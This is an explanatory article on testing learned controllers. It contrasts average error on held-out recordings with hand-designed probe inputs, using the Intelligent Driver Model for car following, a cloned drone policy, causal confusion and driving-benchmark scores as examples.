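# Testing a learned controller with designed inputs and with held-out data

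## Learned controllers and the two kinds of test

A controller is the part of a machine that turns measurements into actions. A thermostat, for example, reads a temperature and switches a boiler on or off. An engineer writes the rule for a traditional controller, whereas a training procedure fits the rule for a learned one. The learned rule is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters. Engineers can tell very little from those parameters about what the machine will do in a given situation, so anyone who wants to rely on the controller has to test it.

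One common test measures the controller's average error on recorded data not used in training. In another, a tester designs situations, such as an empty road or a distance sensor at the end of its range, and examines the controller's action in each. A controller can do well on one test and badly on the other.

### How a controller learns its rule

A learned controller's policy is the function it uses to map its inputs to an action. The term also covers hand-written rules. *An Active Inference Model of Car Following* (Wei, McDonald and colleagues, 2023), for example, describes every model of a driver as a policy that maps the driver's observations to an acceleration. Some policies use only the latest observation, and others use the whole history.

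Behaviour cloning trains a policy to reproduce an expert's recorded actions. The data are pairs: an input x that the expert faced, and the action u that the expert took. Training adjusts the policy's parameters θ until its outputs lie as close as possible to the recorded actions, most simply by least squares:

`minimise over θ: (1/N) · Σ (policy_θ(x_i) − u_i)²`

Wei and colleagues state the aim more generally, as making the recorded actions as probable as possible under the policy. Least squares is the special case in which the policy's output is a bell curve of fixed width around its prediction. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2020), which covers networks that drive straight from sensor data, calls this kind of imitation the dominant approach.

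Reinforcement learning needs no expert. The policy acts, usually in a simulator, a formula gives each step a reward, and training shifts the policy towards actions that bring a larger total reward. The designer specifies the desired behaviour through the reward. Hart, Okhrin and Treiber (2021), in *Formulation and validation of a car-following model based on deep reinforcement learning*, rewarded a simulated driver for keeping a chosen distance. They penalised it for closing in so fast that only hard braking could prevent a crash, and for abrupt changes of acceleration. Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, penalised their policy for the fuel burned by its own car and the 24 cars behind it. In November 2022 a team ran controllers of this type in 100 vehicles on Interstate 24 near Nashville. *Field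 Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024) describes this as the largest field test of automated vehicles meant to smooth traffic. The team's own technical account is *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (2024).

Whichever method the engineer uses, the policy learns from some situations more than others. Its training distribution is how often different inputs occur in the data it learned from, and people shape that distribution, sometimes drastically. Lichtlé and colleagues trained on four recorded journeys full of stop-and-go waves and left out free-flowing traffic, to focus the training on the waves they wanted to smooth. Hart and colleagues generated the motion of the car in front with a random process and clipped its speed to between 0 and 16.6 m/s. Wei and colleagues started from drone recordings of a highway in China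 and kept only drivers with another car at most 60 m ahead, so their training data has no examples of driving on an empty road.

### Recorded or designed, open or closed

A held-out test set consists of recorded examples from the same source as the training data that are not used in training. Wei and colleagues trained on the westbound lanes of their highway and tested on the eastbound ones. Testers usually give the policy each recorded input in turn and compare its action with what the human did. This is an open-loop test, meaning that the policy's actions do not affect its later inputs. In a closed-loop test, each action can change what the policy receives next. For example, if the policy brakes, the gap to the car ahead widens, and the next input includes the wider gap.

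Recorded and designed data can each be used in either open-loop or closed-loop tests. Lichtlé and colleagues used held-out recordings in closed loop. They replayed the speed of a real leading car from six journeys outside the training set and had their policy drive a simulated car behind it, so that car's gap and speed depended on the policy's earlier actions. When the policy controlled 4 per cent of 200 simulated cars and no cars changed lanes, fuel economy rose by 4 to 20 per cent, depending on the journey. Hart and colleagues also tested in closed loop, but they designed the leader's speed profile themselves and included an emergency stop at 9 m/s².

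A static probe is an open-loop test with a designed input. The tester gives one input to a frozen policy (one whose parameters no longer change) and records the action without letting it affect the next input. The input must include everything the policy takes in. Lichtlé and colleagues' policy takes in its own speed over the past half second, and Hart and colleagues' takes in its current acceleration, so a probe of either must supply a recent past consistent with the situation being tested.

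How a policy was trained affects which tests can be used on it. A policy trained by reinforcement learning has no expert's action to match, and it may drive safely in a way that no human does. Tampuu and colleagues therefore restrict open-loop comparison with recordings to imitation learning. They add that even there, a small prediction error is only loosely connected with good driving. Static probes work for both kinds of policy, because the tester decides what counts as a pass.

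### Following another car

Car following is a good small example. The controller has three inputs: the gap s to the car in front, measured bumper to bumper; its own speed v; and the closing speed dv, which is its own speed minus the leader's. Its one output is an acceleration, which is negative for braking. Neural networks have done this job since 2003, according to the history in *Human-Like Autonomous Car-Following Model with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), and hand-written formulas have done it for much longer.

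The best-known formula is the Intelligent Driver Model, which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, used in 2000 to reproduce traffic jams on German motorways. It is still in wide use. *Direct Data-driven Predictive Control* (2026) relies on it for simulated human drivers, and *Dynamics-matched Physical Reservoir Computing for Undersensed Traffic Prediction* (2026) on a variant. In the form used here it reads:

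`acceleration = a · [1 − (v/v0)^4 − (s*/s)^2]`

`s* = s0 + v·T + v·dv / (2·sqrt(a·b))`

Here v0 is the speed the driver would choose on an empty road, T the time gap the driver likes to keep, s0 the distance left to the next car in a standing queue, a the maximum acceleration and b a comfortable rate of braking. `s*` is the gap the driver wants at this moment. Round example values are v0 = 30 m/s (108 km/h), T = 1.5 s, s0 = 2 m, a = 1 m/s² and b = 2 m/s². Treiber and colleagues used values close to these, except for a slightly lower maximum acceleration of 0.73 m/s².

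The first two terms in the square bracket pull the car up to its desired speed, and the third holds it back from the car ahead. When the two cars travel at equal speed, dv is zero, and the pull and the restraint cancel at one particular gap:

`equilibrium gap = (s0 + v·T) / sqrt(1 − (v/v0)^4)`

At 20 m/s the wanted gap is 2 + 30 = 32 m and the square root is about 0.896, so the car settles 32 / 0.896 ≈ 35.7 m behind its leader. At the same speed, if the gap is 20 m, the formula gives about −1.8 m/s², which is firm braking. If the gap is 100 m, it gives +0.7 m/s².

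The last term of the wanted gap increases the gap when the car is closing on something ahead. A car heading for a stationary obstacle needs a steady deceleration of v²/(2s) to stop in time. Treiber and colleagues show that at high closing speeds the model brakes at roughly that rate squared, divided by b. It therefore brakes more gently than the necessary rate when that rate is below b, and harder when it is above b. At 20 m/s with a stopped car 100 m ahead, the necessary deceleration is 2 m/s², and the full formula gives an acceleration of −2.2 m/s².

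These answers apply to one imaginary driver. When Hart and colleagues fitted the model to a real driver in Naples, they got a time gap of 0.83 s and a maximum acceleration of 4.32 m/s². With those values, the equilibrium gap at 20 m/s is only 23 m, and a gap of 20 m gives an acceleration of about −1.2 m/s². Sign conventions also matter. Wei and colleagues count relative speed as positive when the leader is pulling away, the reverse of the convention here, so a probe written for one convention describes a quite different situation under the other.

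### Both tests on one network

Suppose an engineer uses the formula to drive a simulated car behind many different leaders, records the three inputs and the acceleration ten times a second, and trains a small network to predict the acceleration from the inputs. This is behaviour cloning with the formula as the expert. Using a formula is convenient because the engineer can compute the expert's acceleration for any input, whereas data from human drivers covers only the situations they encountered.

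For the held-out test, the engineer sets some of the journeys aside before training. After training, the network predicts the acceleration at every moment of those journeys, and the engineer averages the size of the differences between the predicted and recorded values. The result is a single number, say 0.05 m/s². Every recorded moment counts equally, so each situation is weighted by its share of time on the road.

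For the other test the engineer writes down a few situations and works out what the formula does in each:

| Situation | Gap s (m) | Speed v (m/s) | Closing speed dv (m/s) | Formula's acceleration (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled behind a car | 35.7 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Too close, equal speeds | 20 | 20 | 0 | −1.8 |
| Far behind, equal speeds | 100 | 20 | 0 | +0.7 |
| Standing in a queue | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
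| Empty road | 200 | 20 | 0 | +0.8 |
| Stopped car ahead | 100 | 20 | 20 | −2.2 |
| Much faster car just ahead | 20 | 20 | −10 | −2.9 |

The empty road appears as a gap of 200 m because a sensor has to report something. Hart and colleagues use the same convention, with 200 m standing for any larger gap and for no leader at all. Each row becomes a probe once the engineer adds an expected response, which is the condition the action must satisfy to pass. The condition may be a value with some tolerance, a range, a direction ("brakes harder than in the row above") or an equality between two actions. Together, the probes form a probe set.

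In the last row, the leader is pulling away at 10 m/s and the gap will double in two seconds, yet the formula brakes harder than it does behind a car of equal speed. This is a defect in the algebra. A large negative closing speed makes the wanted gap negative, about −39 m here, and squaring it produces a large braking term. Hart and colleagues' version of the formula prevents this by never letting the wanted gap fall below s0, which changes the answer to +0.8 m/s². A network that had copied the original formula perfectly would also brake at 2.9 m/s², and this would be counted as correct in the held-out test because the formula supplied the reference answers. The error can be found only by comparing that row with what a driver ought to do.

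The designed list has its own weakness because somebody chose the cases. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2020), who developed *RoCUS*, a method for examining robot controllers, argue that testers spend much effort on extreme cases and too little on representative ones. Their example is a self-driving car that swerves badly when it meets a farm animal at 60 miles per hour. If the car will only drive in New York City, it would be more useful for its owner to know that it swerves a little whenever a pedestrian steps towards it. Unlike the seven hand-written rows, held-out data give some indication of how common each situation is, provided that the recordings resemble the place where the controller will work.

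### Where designed inputs come from

Control engineers have long inspected controllers by plotting them. With two inputs, the output forms a surface on which a cliff, a dent or a slope in the wrong direction is easy to see. For the car-following formula, we can fix the closing speed at zero and plot acceleration against gap and speed. Acceleration is zero at a gap of 17 m when the speed is 10 m/s, 36 m at 20 m/s and 55 m at 25 m/s, and this gap grows without limit as the speed approaches 30 m/s. A sweep changes one input in steps while holding the others fixed, so it follows a single line across such a surface.

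Plotting becomes impractical beyond a few inputs, so the tester has to pick points, as software engineers always have. A unit test gives one small piece of a program a fixed input and checks the output against an answer written in advance. Boundary-value tests use inputs at the edges of the permitted range and just to either side of them, because programmers often make mistakes there, such as writing "less than" instead of "less than or equal to", or dividing by a reading that can be exactly zero. For a distance sensor that reads up to 200 m, natural choices include 0, 0.1, 199.9 and 200 m. Neither technique requires knowing how the program works inside, so both can also be used on neural networks. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) showed this for networks that process language.

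One of the earliest papers on learned driving, Pomerleau's *ALVINN* (1988), included a test with a designed input. Pomerleau trained a network with 1,217 inputs, from a camera and a laser range finder, to steer a van along a road. On simulated images not used in training, the network chose a direction within two steps of the correct one, on a 45-step scale, about 90 per cent of the time. It then steered the real van along a 400-metre path through woods at half a metre per second. For the designed input, Pomerleau replaced the range finder's signal with a constant image of a world without obstacles and left the camera running. The driving did not get noticeably worse, so the network did not need the range finder to follow a road. Pomerleau expected a different result off-road, where the van would have to avoid obstacles.

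## What error on a held-out test set measures

### An average over situations

Held-out error averages a score over every frame (one recorded moment) in the test set. The score is usually the size of the difference between the policy's action and the recorded one, or that difference squared. Grouping the frames by situation makes the structure of the average visible:

`held-out error = p_1·e_1 + p_2·e_2 + … + p_K·e_K`

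Here p_k is the share of test frames that belong to situation k, and e_k is the policy's average error in that situation. The shares don't depend on how much a mistake in each situation would matter.

Suppose a car-following policy is wrong by 5 m/s² on 0.1 per cent of frames. An error of this size is dangerous. At 20 m/s with a stopped car 40 m ahead, a driver must brake at 5 m/s² to stop in time, so a policy that coasts is wrong by 5 m/s². The squared error on each such frame is 25, so these frames add 0.001 × 25 = 0.025 to the mean squared error. If the policy is off by 0.05 m/s² everywhere else, the other frames add about 0.0025, for a total of 0.0275. The root mean squared error is then 0.17 m/s², the same as for a policy that is off by a harmless 0.17 m/s² on every frame. The mean absolute error rises only from 0.050 to 0.055 m/s². If the recorded drivers never came upon a stopped car,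 the test set has no such frames and the mistake adds nothing to either measure.

*Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) describes real driving data as almost entirely uneventful, with few near-collisions or abrupt pedestrian crossings and not many turns or merges. Average accuracy on such data can hide large differences in how well models handle the less common situations. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) breaks down the accuracy of three networks that choose between accelerating, braking, turning left and turning right from dashboard video. The weakest network was right on 78 per cent of all frames and the strongest on 83 per cent. Both scored 90 per cent on straight driving, but in turns the weakest was right 32 per cent of the time and the strongest 51 per cent, a gap of 19 points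 compared with five overall.

### What the average is good for

Held-out error is a good estimate of how accurate the policy will be, on average, on more data from the same source. Because the test examples are a sample, the estimate comes with a confidence interval:

`95% interval ≈ mean ± 1.96 · (standard deviation / √n)`

The tester should count journeys, not frames, as n, because frames a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical. If 100 held-out journeys have an average error of 0.050 m/s², and the averages for each journey have a standard deviation of 0.020 m/s², the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.046 to 0.054 m/s². This interval accounts for chance in the selection of test journeys, but it is a poor guide to rare events. If one journey in a hundred includes an emergency stop, a random set of 100 journeys has a 37 per cent chance of including none.

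The tester can also use the held-out set to compare two policies. Both receive the same inputs and reference actions, and the tester can subtract their errors journey by journey, so a difficult journey counts equally against both. The tester can also detect a policy that has memorised its training examples, because its error is much larger on the held-out examples than on the training ones.

Probes are picked by hand, so they provide neither an estimate of how often a policy is right on the road nor a neutral comparison between policies. A policy that passes six out of seven probes isn't necessarily right six-sevenths of the time, and no confidence interval can be put around that fraction. Two policies can be tested on the same probes, but another tester's choice of probes might reverse their ranking.

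### Held-out error and driving quality

A developer usually wants to know whether the car will drive well, and uses held-out error as a proxy because it is easier to measure. Researchers have tested several times how well this error predicts driving performance.

Codevilla and colleagues trained 45 steering networks in CARLA, a driving simulator, saved them at various stages of training, and compared each one's held-out error with its success in 25 navigation trials. They measured the relation with a correlation coefficient, whose size ranges from 0 for no linear relation to 1 for an exact one. Among the half of the networks with the lower errors, in a town and weather absent from training, the coefficient was only 0.39 in size for mean squared error and 0.61 for absolute error. They also weighted each error by the car's speed, reasoning that mistakes matter more at high speed, but this did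 not strengthen the correlation.

Changing the test data helped most. Adding images from two cameras angled 30 degrees to the left and right raised the coefficient for mean squared error to 0.77. These images resemble what the car would see after drifting off course, so the average error now included some situations in which the policy had to steer back.

They also tried using held-out error to choose the best driver among two to four candidates. Choosing the candidate with the lowest mean squared error was correct in 6 of 12 cases, while choosing at random would have been correct in 4 or 5. Choosing the candidate with the fewest frames on which the error exceeded a tenth of the correct steering angle was correct in 10.

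In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) found that the network with the lower held-out error did worse on a designed test. At the self-driving car company Waymo, they trained one network only to imitate about 60 days of human driving. They trained another with added examples in which the car had been knocked off its path, and with penalties for collisions and for leaving the road. The imitation-only network had the lower error on 10,000 held-out examples. But when the researchers started the car off-centre on the approach to a bend in simulation, that network recovered in none of 20 trials, while the other recovered in all of them.

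The conflict is clearest in scores on nuPlan, a benchmark built from 1,300 hours of recorded driving. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) compared several planners, programs that output a path for the next eight seconds. The open-loop score measures how closely the path matches the human driver's. The closed-loop score covers collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort while the planner drives a simulated car. Both run from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

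| Planner | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score, other cars replayed |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | 86 | 50 |
| PDM-Closed | 42 | 93 |
| PDM-Hybrid | 84 | 93 |
| Intelligent Driver Model | 38 | 76 |
| Replay of the human's drive | 100 | 94 |

PDM-Open is a small network that receives the centre line of the route and the car's own recent motion. It has no information about other vehicles, yet it had the best open-loop score of any planner in the comparison. PDM-Closed, which is not learned, generates 15 candidate paths with the Intelligent Driver Model, simulates each and picks the best. It may drive well and still lose most of its open-loop points if it takes a different lane from the human. Its closed-loop result somewhat overstates how well it drives, because Dauner and colleagues modelled its selection rule closely on the benchmark's own scoring.

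PDM-Hybrid keeps the first two seconds of PDM-Closed's path and uses a network to adjust the rest. This adjustment doubled the open-loop score but didn't change how the simulated car drove, because its steering and speed depend only on the first two seconds of the path.

*Towards learning-based planning* (2024) reports that the most common scores among entrants to the nuPlan competition were 0.80 to 0.85 in open-loop tests and 0.65 to 0.70 in closed-loop tests. The benchmark's developers interpret this drop as a failure of learned planners to generalise. The drop is weak evidence of that, because the two scores measure different things and a point on one need not equal a point on the other.

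### Offline scores that do better

More recently, *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) looked for offline scores that track driving more closely. It gathered published results for methods tested in closed loop on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in CARLA. For seven methods, it reported a rank correlation, which compares only the order of the methods, of −0.36 between displacement error (the average distance between the planned and recorded paths) and driving score. A good predictor would be near −1, since low error should go with high scores. The seven pairs of numbers in the paper's table, which come from *Hydra-NeXt* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), give −0.14 instead, but with so few methods neither value is distinguishable from zero. The method with the smallest displacement error, 0.73 m, successfully completed under 10 per cent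 of the routes, while the method that drove best, with an error of 0.92 m, completed 48 per cent.

A richer offline score from NAVSIM, a benchmark based on real recordings, did much better. Its rank correlation with the Bench2Drive driving score was 0.90 across eight methods. The score is calculated from a planned path of four seconds:

`score = NC · DAC · (5·TTC + 2·C + 5·EP) / 12`

NC covers avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault, DAC staying on the drivable area, TTC keeping a safe time to collision, C comfort, and EP progress along the route.

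Displacement error treats equally large departures from the human's path alike. In an example from Aich and colleagues, merging left and merging right on a motorway may be equally far from the recorded path, although one of them hits a car in the next lane. The NAVSIM score is based on the consequences of the planned path, largely the same ones that the closed-loop score counts. Both scores also multiply by penalties, so good comfort cannot make up for a crash. Progress was the best single predictor of the closed-loop score, at 0.83, because Bench2Drive penalises slow driving. Collision avoidance reached only 0.45, since all eight methods scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on it, too close together to rank them well.

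The figure of 0.90 should be treated with some caution. The eight methods are not the seven used for displacement error, so the two measures were not compared directly, and the methods differ in their sensors and training data as well as in their planning. When Aich and colleagues compared 82 variants of one driving network in CARLA, the NAVSIM score did worse than a much simpler measure of their own. They kept the ordinary error but gave more weight to frames on which the network was uncertain, judged by how much its output varied when parts of it were randomly switched off. Their measure's correlation with driving score was 0.69, against 0.61 for the best earlier measure. It in effect replaces the shares p_k with weights that favour difficult frames.

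Some evidence also supports plain held-out error. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 Waymo report which found that, within one family of networks trained at different scales, closed-loop failures fell along a regular curve as open-loop error fell. The relationship did not hold between families. So a developer who is only enlarging a network and its training set has better reason to trust held-out error than one who is choosing between designs.

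### A drone that copied its last command

A policy can have almost no held-out error and still be useless, as a drone study from November 2026 shows. In *AERO-VPA*, Lee (2026) used behaviour cloning to train a policy to fly a simulated quadcopter through forests. The expert was a planner with access to every tree's position, and it supplied about 5.5 million frames. The policy received a camera image with depth, the direction of the next waypoint, and the drone's own state, including the last velocity command sent to the motors' controller. It produced the next velocity commands.

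On 5,000 held-out frames from the expert's flights, the policy's median error was 0.02 m/s. In closed loop, it completed none of 60 missions. It crashed in 31 and ran out of time in the other 29.

To find out why, Lee replaced one input in a held-out frame with the same input from another frame and measured how much the policy's command changed. The expert's commands in two such frames typically differed by 1.13 m/s. Swapping the last command changed the output by 0.85 m/s and brought it within 0.31 m/s of the expert's command in the other frame. Swapping either the image or the waypoint changed the output by 0.01 m/s. The policy was repeating its last command and hardly responding to the trees in the image or the destination given by the waypoint.

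The held-out error is low because the expert flies smoothly. Each of its commands is within about 0.02 m/s of the one before, so a policy that repeats the last command gets almost every held-out frame right. When that policy flies the drone, the last command is its own. If that command is slightly wrong, the policy repeats the error instead of correcting it, and the drone drifts.

Each swap is a static test in which a different scene should produce a different command. The inputs are artificial, since a command from one moment may not fit the velocity measured at another, but that seems unlikely to explain why the policy ignored the image.

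A policy trained without the last command also failed every mission. It copied the drone's measured velocity instead, and its held-out error was 0.04 m/s. Lee then used DAgger, in which the policy flies, the expert supplies the correct action for the states the policy reaches, and training continues on the enlarged data. The resulting policy completed 38 of 180 missions, or 21 per cent. On states reached during its flights, the original cloned policy had a median error of 0.50 m/s, 25 times its held-out error.

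The DAgger policy still copied its last command on the expert's frames. The image sometimes had a large effect, but only on states from the policy's own flights. The result of a swap test, like held-out error, therefore depends on the frames the tester starts from. A later policy that received neither the last command nor the velocity responded to the image and the waypoint. Its held-out error was 0.31 m/s, about fifteen times that of the original policy, and it completed 13 per cent of its missions. It had also had three rounds of DAgger, so these results can't be attributed to the missing inputs alone.

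The largest gain came from adding a hand-written safety layer outside the network, which remembers nearby obstacles and overrides dangerous commands. It raised the first DAgger policy's success rate to 52 per cent. All these results come from simulated forests without wind or moving obstacles, with one training run per policy, and a policy with no successes in 60 missions could still have a true success rate of up to about 5 per cent. These limitations do not affect the contrast between a held-out error of 0.02 m/s and a policy that cannot reliably reach its waypoints.

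### Causal confusion

The drone is a case of causal confusion, in which a cloned policy relies on something that accompanies the expert's action without causing it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network that sees the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on. This rule predicts braking correctly in the training data and in any held-out data from the same drivers, because the light and braking always occur together. When the network drives the car, the light stays off until the network brakes, so the network never starts braking.

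de Haan and colleagues produced the effect deliberately by showing policies for simple control tasks and video games the expert's previous action. All their policies had almost no error on held-out data. Those that saw the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never did. In the game Pong, the policy with the extra information had the lower held-out error and the worse play, so a developer choosing by held-out error would have picked the wrong one. They found the same pattern in another team's driving experiment, set in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A network that received the car's past positions predicted held-out actions better than one without them, but drove about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions.

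*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls the version with previous actions the copycat problem. It can also occur in car following. Suppose the acceleration in the recordings typically changes by 0.5 m/s² over a second. At ten frames a second, a network that takes in the current acceleration and returns it unchanged will be wrong by about 0.05 m/s². The example network in the previous section had the same held-out error, even though the network here ignores the car in front.

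More data of the same kind may not help. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes a robot policy that can reproduce part of the expert's action exactly by copying an input, so this shortcut remains optimal however many examples it sees. The paper also notes that researchers disagree over the diagnosis. Some blame the change in inputs once a policy acts for itself, and do not regard confusion about causes as a separate problem. The two accounts are compatible in the drone's case, because copying did no harm on the expert's frames but caused failure when the policy's own commands replaced the expert's.

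Developers who suspect a particular shortcut can train against it and then test for it. Bansal and colleagues worried that their network would stop at a stop sign only if the car was already slowing down, so they removed the record of past motion from half of the training examples. They then ran 20 simulated scenarios with and without the stop signs, and the network behaved correctly in every one.

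### Many functions with the same error

Even where no shortcut beats the right answer, the data may not determine how the policy behaves. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified when it can produce many different functions that do equally well on held-out data. These functions may behave very differently in use.

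Car following gives a simple example. Suppose the recordings contain only gaps of up to 60 m, as Wei and colleagues' did. Let f be a policy that matches the Intelligent Driver Model perfectly, and define another policy g by

`g(s, v, dv) = f(s, v, dv) − 0.02 · max(0, s − 60)`

The added term is zero for any gap up to 60 m, so f and g give the same action on every training and held-out frame. The sensor reports an empty road as a gap of 200 m. With that reading and a speed of 20 m/s, f accelerates at 0.8 m/s². The added term in g is 0.02 × (200 − 60) = 2.8, so g brakes at 2.8 − 0.8 = 2.0 m/s².

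Training does not rule out g, even though nobody would write it on purpose. The function a network learns depends on the data, the network's design, its random starting values and the details of the training procedure. Real networks seldom match exactly on the test set, but their errors are often close, and close errors can hide differences in behavior just as large. Codevilla and colleagues examined two of their steering networks with similar held-out errors. One completed most of its trials, and the other crashed in every one, usually because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction.

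A larger held-out set can help distinguish two policies that differ slightly on the kinds of input it contains, but no increase in size will distinguish f from g, because no recording from that source includes a gap of more than 60 m. Testing both policies on one designed input with a gap of 200 m is enough to distinguish them.

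## How a set of probes is built

One designed input was enough to tell f from g because we already knew where the two policies differed. A tester with an unfamiliar policy doesn't know this and needs a set of inputs that together would expose many possible faults. The work has seven steps: listing the inputs and their physical ranges, picking a normal starting point, choosing the probes, writing down the expected response to each, freezing the policy, recording its actions, and scoring them.

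### From the list of inputs to the score

Each input needs a unit, a sign convention, and a lowest and highest value. For the car-following policy, we can take a gap of 0 to 200 m, a speed of 0 to 40 m/s and a closing speed of −40 to 40 m/s. *A Knowledge-Informed Deep Learning Paradigm for Generalizable and Stability-Optimized Car-Following Models* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2025) used the same speed range to generate training examples, but limited gaps to 0.1 to 100 m and speed differences to at most 5 m/s. A tester who used those ranges would never test the policy on a car approaching stationary traffic at 20 m/s, because the speed difference is also 20 m/s.

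Choosing each input from its own range can also produce impossible combinations. For example, a speed of 5 m/s with a closing speed of 20 m/s means the leader is reversing at 15 m/s. The tester can avoid this by choosing the leader's speed, from 0 to 40 m/s, and calculating the closing speed from it. A simulator can do the calculation for more complicated inputs. *Gimitest* (2026), a testing tool for policies trained by reinforcement learning, lets the tester either set the simulator's state or alter the policy's observations directly.

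A set of probes normally starts with a situation that is common in the training data and has an obvious right action. Here it is a gap of 35.7 m behind a leader, with both vehicles travelling at 20 m/s, where the acceleration should be about zero. Failure at this point often means a mistake in the test itself, such as feeding km/h to a policy that expects m/s. Most other probes change one or two inputs from this point, which makes it easier to see what changed the action.

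After choosing the probes, the tester writes down the expected response to each, with a tolerance. The expected response may come from physics, a reference formula or the rules of the road. The tester has to write it down before running the policy, because it is easy to justify a result after seeing it.

Freezing the policy means fixing everything that could make the same input produce a different action. Some policies choose at random among several actions. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) removes this randomness by always taking the most likely action. That makes the test repeatable but leaves the less likely actions untested, even though the policy will sometimes take them in use.

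Other policies have a memory, and the tester must set that too. *Humanoid Locomotion with a Fly-Inspired Recurrent Controller* (Guan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested a frozen policy that makes a simulated humanoid robot walk and carries 3,609 internal values from one step to the next. Setting those values to zero typically changed the largest component of the action by 2.4, on a scale clipped at ±20. Setting all the body measurements and commands to zero changed it by 1.5. For this policy, a probe that specified only the sensor readings would leave out the memory, which affects the action at least as much.

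The tester should record the policy's own output as well as the command that reaches the machine. If a limiter caps braking at 9 m/s², outputs of −9 and −25 m/s² produce the same command. Each probe passes or fails, and a probe that compares two actions counts once. Pass rates are more useful by type of situation than as one total, since a policy that passes nine probes in ten may still fail every probe that involves a stopped car.

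### Choosing the inputs

Single edge cases, such as a speed of exactly zero or a gap at the sensor's limit, are the cheapest choice.

A sweep takes more probes than a single test, but it shows how the controller's output changes as one input varies. If the tester holds the speed at 20 m/s and the closing speed at zero and raises the gap from 10 to 200 m in steps of 10, the Intelligent Driver Model's acceleration rises from −9.4 m/s² to +0.8 m/s² and crosses zero between 30 and 40 m. If a learned policy's acceleration dipped halfway through the same sweep, the dip would be easy to see on a plot, even if each value looked reasonable on its own.

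A full grid tests every combination of levels. Its corners are the combinations in which every input is at one end of its range. Half of the eight corners for gap, speed and closing speed are useless here, because the leader would be reversing at 40 m/s or travelling at 80 m/s. If the tester uses the leader's speed instead of closing speed, the speeds at all eight corners are possible.

The cost depends heavily on the number of inputs:

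| Method | Probes for 3 inputs | Probes for 10 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Corners | 8 | 1,024 |
| Sweeps, ten levels of each input | 30 | 100 |
| Every pair of inputs, ten levels each | 300 | 4,500 |
| Full grid, ten levels each | 1,000 | 10,000,000,000 |

At a thousandth of a second per probe, the last grid's ten billion probes would take 116 days, or less if many ran in parallel. Nobody can write ten billion expected responses by hand, so the grid is only useful with a rule that a computer can check, such as "a larger gap never means harder braking".

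When a policy takes in camera images, the tester can't test even all the corners of the input space, but can replace a whole input, for example with the same input from another recording, as Lee did with the drone. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) replaced the inputs of VAD, a network that plans a car's path from camera images and the car's own motion. With blank images, VAD detected nothing around the car, yet its planned paths barely got worse. When they set the car's speed to 100 m/s, the paths became highly impractical.

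The blank images are the more informative of these two probes. A planner that drives almost as well without its cameras isn't using them much. But no path is sensible at 360 km/h, so a strange one shows only that the planner uses the speed. A speed taken from another recording would have tested the same dependence with a realistic value. Li and colleagues attribute the low use of the cameras partly to the data, 74 per cent of which is straight driving. Tang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status*, attribute it more to planner designs that mix the car's own motion into the map of the scene early on.

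Guan and colleagues found a similar blind spot in the humanoid. They made six input replacements at each of 252 moments from its walks, 1,512 in all. Three of the six were artificial depth images, and none of these changed the robot's action. The robot had completed 61 of 63 simulated walks with a constant depth image, so its success at walking did not show whether it could use a real one.

### What one-at-a-time sweeps miss

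Sweeps from a single starting point cover three lines through the space of gap, speed and closing speed. Suppose a policy matches the Intelligent Driver Model except that it coasts whenever the gap is under 25 m and the closing speed is over 5 m/s. At a gap of 20 m and a closing speed of 10 m/s, it would hit the leader in two seconds. The gap sweep keeps the closing speed at zero, the closing-speed sweep keeps the gap at 35.7 m, and the speed sweep leaves both unchanged. All three miss the fault because it appears only when the gap and closing speed change together.

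*Causal Agents* (Roelofs, Sun and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of two pedestrians blocking a car's path. Removing either one alone doesn't change what the car should do, so a tester who removes road users one at a time would conclude that neither matters.

Testing every pair of inputs catches faults of this kind with a fraction of the probes a grid needs, as long as the fault shows when the other inputs are at their normal values. It can still miss a fault that requires three unusual values at once. Another way to save probes is to test only the hardest cases and infer the rest. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) does this by assuming that an autopilot behaves rationally, so that a few critical cases cover a very large number of others. This assumption is risky for a learned policy, because ordinary training does not ensure that a policy that succeeds in a hard case will also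 succeed in an easier one.

### CheckList and its three types of test

In 2020 Ribeiro and colleagues introduced CheckList, a systematic method for building probes for language-processing networks. The tester lists the abilities a task requires, such as handling negation, and writes up to three types of test for each.

A minimum functionality test is a simple input with a known answer. For example, a network that judges whether a text is favourable should not rate "The food is not poor" as negative. In car following, an equivalent test is the settled position, where the acceleration should be close to zero.

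An invariance test changes the input in a way that should not affect the output. Replacing one city with another in a tweet about an airline should not change the tweet's rating. In car following, a leader at the limit of the sensor's range should have almost no influence, so the policy should act the same whether that leader holds its speed or pulls away.

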